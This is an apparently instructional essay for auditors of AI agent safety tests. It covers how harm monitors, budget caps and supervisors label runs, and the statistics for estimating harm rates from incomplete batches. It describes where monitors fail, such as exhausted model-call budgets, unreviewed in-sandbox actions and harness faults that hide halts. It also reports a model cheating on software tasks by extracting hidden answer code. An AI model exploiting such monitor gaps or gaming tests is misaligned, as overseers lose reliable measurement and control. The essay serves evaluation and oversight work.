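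Codex reviews only actions that need permission to go beyond the sandbox's limits. On internal traffic from March 2026, OpenAI found that its reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that roughly 8% of actions needed a review. Reviewing so few saves a lot of money, but the check would miss an agent opening another team's password file inside the sandbox.

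*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system with four levels of checks: fixed rules, a classifier with text patterns, a language model and a person. By default, the language model has a budget of 100 calls per day. When that runs out, the system continues with weaker checks, relying on the rules and the classifier. If any level crashes or times out, however, the system blocks the action.

Fokou sent 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly to the checks, without an agent. The default setting blocked 98.9% of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. The strictest setting blocked all the harmful actions but also 36% of the legitimate ones.

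These results are weaker evidence than they appear. They come from one independent author's tests of his own system, and he added rules after early tests exposed gaps. The tests found no false positives among 50 actions, but the true rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, 92% of 40-step runs would have at least one false positive.

The tests also don't show how well the system works after the model budget runs out. Fokou argues that it stays safe with only the cheaper levels, but reports no test of them alone. The language model decided 73 of the 280 harmful cases, or 26%. In the default setting, it also replaces the classifier for seven kinds of action, including deleting files and sending email, because the classifier flagged too many harmless actions. Those seven kinds could lose the most protection when the model is unavailable.

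The daily limit suits one person's assistant better than a batch. If 8% of the 40,000 steps in the worked example needed the model, the batch would use up the 100 calls after about 31 of its 1,000 runs. The remaining runs would get a weaker check, so measured harm could depend on the order of the scenarios. One agent stuck in a loop could also use up the budget for the other runs.

An auditor can avoid both problems by giving each run its own allowance, such as four model calls. A run that uses up its allowance should pause if it can reach a real service. In a sealed sandbox, it can continue under cheaper rule-based checks, provided the log shows which check was used on each step.

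### When a flag, a cap and an error coincide

Suppose an agent copies another team's passwords into a shared folder at step 22. The model call for that step takes the run past its $2.00 cap, and the sandbox crashes just after the copy. The harm check flags the action 25 seconds later. If the supervisor records the run as ending in an error, it may rerun the scenario and lose the record of the harmful attempt. If it records that the run hit its cap, someone reading the log may conclude that the agent did no harm in the first 22 steps.

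A supervisor can avoid this by applying its rules in a fixed order:

```
when a run stops for any reason:
    stop the agent and everything it started
    finish any checks still waiting
    if there is a flag: end as HALTED
    else if a check has no answer: hold for a person
    else if a cap was reached: end as CAPPED
    else if there was an error: end as ERROR, perhaps rerun
    else: end as REFUSAL or COMPLETED
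    log every condition that applied
```

**The supervisor runs any waiting checks before it labels the run**, even if the agent has submitted its answer, because the last step may be the harmful one. Once the agent has stopped, it can't do harm while a check is delayed, so the supervisor can retry the check for much longer than it could during the run. The check needs a separate budget, since the run's budget may be used up.

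**A flag takes precedence over a cap** because a halt may require extra work, such as revoking the run's credentials, and because the auditor needs to know that the check reported harm much more than exactly when the budget ran out.

**A flag takes precedence over an error** because an error can lead to a rerun. The drawback is that the supervisor also won't rerun crashed runs with false flags. If 5% of the harmless runs in the worked example crashed near the end, about nine of the crashed runs would already have a false flag. The auditor could review these and then resume them from a checkpoint.

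**A missing answer from a check takes priority over a cap or an error** because a rerun could replace a harmful step that no check had read. If retries don't produce an answer, a person has to read the unread step, which takes time but should rarely be necessary.

When a run both reaches its cap and has an error, the cap takes precedence, because a rerun would give the scenario a second budget and another chance to produce a different result. This rule can be wrong if the error caused the run to reach its cap, for example if an outage used up the clock time. If the log lists both conditions, the auditor can find such cases and decide whether to repeat the run.

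The order also has to work when several parts of the harness fail together. Until 28 October 2026, according to UK AISI, several simultaneous exceptions in Inspect could hide a fatal tool error or a limit. Because Inspect logs an approver's termination as a limit, a fault like this might also hide a halt. Until 25 September, Inspect could score a run as completed after something outside Inspect had cancelled it. Auditors can test for such faults by triggering a flag, a cap and a crash together in a pilot run and checking how the harness records the ending.

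## What a batch that was cut short can show

Even if the supervisor labels every ending correctly, the auditor has to calculate a harm rate from a mix of complete and incomplete runs. The simplest method is to divide the number of harmful runs by the total number of runs, but this treats a harmless run that ended at step 20 as if it had stayed harmless through step 40.

### Harm by step

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early. They use *survival analysis*, which estimates the chance of an event in each period from only the people still under observation. An auditor can similarly estimate the chance of an event at each step from only the runs still under observation at that step.

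Suppose that in the worked example a token cap ends about three quarters of the runs early. The table counts only the first harm in each run.

| Steps | Runs that began this stretch | First harm | Chance of harm | Then ended by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 248 |
| 11 to 20 | 750 | 3 | 0.4% | 247 |
| 21 to 30 | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 247 |
| 31 to 40 | 250 | 2 | 0.8% | 0 |

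The chance of completing all 40 steps without harm is 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.994 × 0.992, or about 98.0%, so the estimated harm rate is 2.0%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Dividing the 10 harmful runs by all 1,000 runs gives 1.0%. Leaving out the capped runs gives 10 in 258, or 3.9%, which is higher because this method removes harmless runs that hit the cap but keeps every harmful run.

The estimate is less certain than one from complete runs. Its 95% interval is about 1.0% to 4.0%, compared with 1.3% to 3.1% for 20 harmful runs in 1,000 complete ones. If the cap had ended every run at step 20, the auditor could report a harm rate of 0.6% by that step but could not report a rate by step 30.

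The method also assumes that capped runs would have gone on to do harm as often as the runs that continued. A token cap could easily break this assumption, since it ends the runs that read and write most, which may be the ones where the agent is struggling. Without the assumption, the harm rate could be anywhere from 1.0% (if no capped run would have turned harmful) to 75% (if all 742 would have). To test the assumption, an auditor could pick 200 capped runs at random and continue them with a larger budget. The table implies that two or three would turn harmful, so ten would be a clear sign that the assumption is wrong.

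A correct flag counts as harm in this table, while a false halt counts as a run that ended early.

### What fixed budgets hide

A budget cap can make a test understate an agent's ability. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with Irregular, tested agents on security tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10.

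A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

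The effect varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more than the usual budget on five public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
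| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their large starting budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a limit on turns or time can stop a score from rising, even when more tokens would otherwise help.

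These studies measured task success, not harm, so they don't show how much a cap lowers a harm rate. But harm that takes many steps, such as breaking into a network, depends on the same abilities. AISI recommends reporting ability as a curve over the budget instead of a single score. An auditor can likewise plot the harm rate by step, and a curve still rising at the cap is a sign that the cap is too low.

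### Three ways to count flagged runs

The treatment of flagged runs can change a result even more than a cap. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time, in three ways:

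| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, so it is less neutral than it may look.

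The same choice arises in the worked example, where the check flags 196 runs, 18 of them correctly, and misses 2 harmful ones. If the auditor counts every flagged run as harmful, the harm rate is 19.6%. If the auditor discards the flagged runs, the rate is only 0.25% (2 in 804), even if a later reading of the transcripts finds both missed runs. Counting the flagged runs as harmless gives 0.2%. The true rate is 2%, so all three estimates are off by a factor of about eight or more. The auditor needs to review the flags or correct for the check's errors.

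### When no run is harmful

An audit that finds no harm still leaves room for some. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 complete runs without harm, this is about 1%. The limit is higher if the runs are incomplete or related:

- If the cap ended 150 of the 300 at step 20, only 150 runs cover all 40 steps. The limit for a full run is then about 2%, unless the auditor combines the two groups by step.
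- If the 300 runs are four attempts at each of 75 scenarios, and the agent always acts the same way in a given scenario, there are really only 75 independent results. The limit is then about 3.9%.

This method can't assess very rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's belief. After 520 harmless trials, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. Even 100,000 harmless trials can't halve the odds of a given rate against half that rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

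Clean results still provide useful evidence in Kaur's analysis. If the rate in question is 1%, 520 harmless trials are stronger evidence of safety than one harmful trial would be of danger. Better scenarios can also help more than extra runs. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure that draws out harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time provides as much evidence in one trial as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1%.

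### When harm decides where the batch ends

Suppose the supervisor stops the batch at the third harmful run, which happens to be run 120. Simple division gives 3/120, or 2.5%. This method overestimates the rate on average, because a batch with this rule always ends on a harmful run. If *r* is the number of harmful runs at which the batch stops, the unbiased estimate is:

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

Here the estimate is 2/119, or 1.7%. The formula in effect leaves out the last run because the stopping rule fixed its result in advance. The 95% interval is still wide, about 0.5% to 5.9%, since there were only three harmful runs.

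Some statisticians would not make this correction. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a *prior*, a range of rates considered plausible, and updates it with the data. The result depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter, which is known as the stopping rule principle. Simple division still overestimates the rate, though, and a Bayesian estimate can still be poor if its prior or its model of the data is wrong.

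### Looking at the results more than once

An auditor may also want to stop as soon as the results look conclusive, but each extra check of the results is another chance to be misled. Suppose an auditor tests whether a model is more or less harmful than its predecessor, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. A single test at the end keeps the chance at 5%, but five evenly spaced tests at the same threshold raise it to about 14%. If the auditor kept collecting data and testing indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be almost certain.

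The simplest remedy is to set a stricter standard for each look. A method by the statistician Stuart Pocock uses the same standard every time. With five looks, testing at the 1.6% level each time keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, a paper published at the ACL conference, applied Pocock's method to 206 models that answer questions about images. They describe six possible reasons to stop:

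- the difference between two models is statistically clear
- the two models are close enough to count as equal
- the estimate for one model is precise enough
- the model is clearly above or below a threshold
- a useful difference has become unlikely
- more data would add little precision

Stopping once the estimate was precise to within 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. Across 1,000 pairs of models, the adaptive method distinguished 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of about 1,200 questions distinguished 55%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the adaptive method could use more questions for difficult pairs.

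These savings probably won't apply when harm is rare. Precision to within 2.5 points is of little use when the rate is 2%. Pocock's method also relies on an approximation that works poorly for small counts, and at that rate a batch of 100 runs would contain only about two harmful ones.

### Tests designed for continuous looking

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control that allows a look after every item. The auditor chooses an acceptable harm rate p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After *n* runs, of which *h* were harmful, the evidence for the higher rate is:

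L = h × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − h) × ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

Suppose the two rates are 1% and 3%, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error. The batch stops when L reaches 2.94, and the auditor concludes that the rate is too high, or when L reaches −2.94, and the auditor concludes that it is acceptable. Each harmful run adds 1.10 to L, and each harmless one subtracts 0.02. A batch with no harm stops after 145 runs, and each harmful run means about 54 more harmless runs are needed to reach the lower limit. Three harmful runs among the first 20 are enough to stop the batch for harm.

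Wald's test needs about 290 runs on average if the true rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%, while a fixed-size test needs a little over 500. But Wald's test only chooses between two rates and doesn't estimate the actual one. If the true rate is 2%, as in the worked example, it would take about 350 runs on average and could easily give either answer.

A *confidence sequence* does provide an estimate. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, and there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. As *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval therefore stays valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. In a version by Herbert Robbins, the interval after *n* runs contains every rate *p* for which:

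C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ > 0.05 / (n + 1)

The left side is the chance of exactly *h* harmful runs in *n* if the rate is *p*, with C(n, h) counting the possible orders. Allowing the batch to stop at any point makes the interval wider than it would be for a batch of fixed size. After 20 harmful runs in 1,000, it is about 0.7% to 4.2%, instead of 1.3% to 3.1%. With no harm in 300 runs, the upper limit is 2.9% instead of 1%.

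The auditor can stop once the whole interval is above or below a chosen threshold, as in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026). But that paper's formula is a poor choice for rare harm because it doesn't account for how little the results vary, so after 1,000 runs it gives a margin of 5.5 percentage points either way.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply the same idea to the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has seen before. The classic estimate of this chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If six types of harm each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of a new type would be about 0.6%. Their method gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often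 the developer checks the results. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than standard ones, including one that allows only a single check. A developer could use it to decide when to stop searching for new problems, but it gives no upper limit on how often known ones recur.

### What medicine learned about stopping for harm

Early drug approvals often relied on the lack of side effects in a small trial as evidence of safety. Kaur notes that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement that a trial be large enough to support its claim and have a plan registered in advance.

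Large clinical trials now commonly have an independent committee that reviews the results at planned points and can recommend stopping. The committee usually needs less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, because continuing a harmful treatment injures patients, while continuing a useful one produces better evidence. Researchers also distrust effect sizes from trials that stopped early, since trials tend to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect.

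A few harmful runs are enough to pause an audit batch that might reach real systems, even if they are too few to estimate the rate of harm reliably. Ending a batch early because the agent looks safe should require much stronger evidence, and someone without a stake in the release should make that decision.

### Adaptive stopping in Inspect

Even a simple rule for Inspect's early-stopping feature can change the measured harm rate. Suppose the supervisor skips the fourth attempt at a scenario after three harmless ones. If the 20 harmful runs come from 20 different scenarios, about five of them would have been fourth attempts, so the audit finds only about 15. If they come from five scenarios in which the agent always misbehaves, the audit finds all 20.

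| Calculation | 20 scenarios, one harmful attempt each | 5 scenarios, four harmful attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs divided by runs that took place | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Average of each scenario's own harm rate | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The true rate is 2% in both cases, but neither calculation gets both right.

AISI's optstop, released in August 2026, is a more careful tool that works with Inspect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its two stopping rules. The *precision* rule stops a group of runs when the interval around its estimate is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide. The *stabilisation* rule stops the group when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. The tool applies both rules to repeats of a single task as well as to the whole group.

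Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks, with ten attempts per task. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and between 59% and 84% when the score was yes or no. Stopping early changed the scores by 0.6 points out of 100 on average and by 2.2 at most.

The savings would be much smaller for rare harm. With a harm rate of 2%, an interval 5 points wide is too wide to distinguish a nearly safe agent from one that does harm in 4% of runs. Narrowing the interval to 2 points would take about 900 runs, almost the whole batch of 1,000.

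When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so the batch runs for longer. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this adjustment. In a separate test on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the adjustment, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% with it.

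That test applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% wouldn't trigger it, and auditors should raise the threshold. They also need to record harm as 1 and safe behaviour as 0. If they reverse these, the estimate will be near 98% and the extra caution will never apply.

The intervals can be too narrow. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The model behind them also can't assign any task a rate below 0.25%.

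Random order matters because a batch that stops early contains only the scenarios that came first. If the five scenarios that produce all the harm are at the end of the list, a batch that stops after 75 scenarios will show none of it. In random order, the chance of missing all five is about 17%. Inspect can shuffle the scenarios but doesn't do so by default.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests trying the tool on finished batches first, then in a "shadow mode" that lets every run continue and records where the tool would have stopped. Shadow mode suits safety audits because it shows whether the runs the tool would have skipped contained harm.

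### Correcting for the check's errors

If auditors know a check's error rates from tests on labelled runs, they can estimate the true harm rate without reviewing every flag. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening. It uses the check's sensitivity and its *specificity*, which is the share of harmless runs that it doesn't flag:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

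In the worked example, the check flags 19.6% of runs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 81.8%. The formula gives 0.014 / 0.718, or about 2%, which is correct.

However, the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 5.4%, even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly. A small mistake in the specificity also changes the estimate a lot. The estimate would be 4.9% if the auditor believed the specificity was 84%, and −0.6%, an impossible value, if the auditor believed it was 80%.

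The correction therefore breaks down when false flags greatly outnumber true ones. It can also fail for other reasons:

- **The check is no better than chance.** If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the formula divides by zero.
- **The runs have a different length.** At 0.5% per step, the check falsely flags 18% of 40-step runs but only about 10% of 20-step runs. If a cap ended every run at step 20 and the auditor still used 81.8%, the estimate would be about −11%.
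- **The scenarios are different** from those used to test the check.
- **The supervisor has rerun flagged runs.** The flagged share then no longer reflects the first attempts.

A better check makes the correction much more useful. Using the second check to confirm flags lowers the flagged share to 3.6%. The corrected estimate is then 2.0%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 3.4%.

Reading transcripts is more reliable. Suppose a person reviews all 196 flagged runs and finds the 18 harmful ones, then reads 200 of the 804 unflagged runs at random and finds no harm. The upper limit on the harm rate among unflagged runs is then about 1.5%, or 12 runs. The batch therefore contains between 18 and about 30 harmful runs, a rate of 1.8% to 3.0%, provided the reviewer makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues similarly extend their method to combine easily obtained labels from a model with a smaller number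 of reliable ones.

### What to disclose

A reader can't tell from a harm rate alone how the batch ended. AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. A safety audit should also publish the number of runs with each ending, along with these details:

| Ending | What the auditor should disclose |
|---|---|
| Completed | How many steps the runs took, how many were harmful, and who or what decided |
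| Capped | Every cap in force, what it counted, and the step at which each run ended |
| Error | The causes, any harm before the failure, which runs the supervisor repeated, and the results of the replaced attempts |
| Refusal | Whether the model or a filter refused, and whether the supervisor asked again or used another model |
| Halted | Which check fired and at which step, its error rates with intervals, how many flags a person confirmed, and how the harm rate counts them |
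| Skipped | The stopping rule and when the auditor chose it, how often anyone looked at the results, and whether the order was random |

Inspect's log has an optional field for the reason each run was skipped, so auditors should make sure their stopping code fills it in.

A short statement for the batch with the token cap could read: "The agent did harm in 10 of 1,000 runs. Another 742 reached the token cap before step 40 without harm. We estimate a harm rate of 0.6% by step 20 and 2.0% by step 40 (95% interval 1.0% to 4.0%), assuming that capped runs would have behaved like the others."
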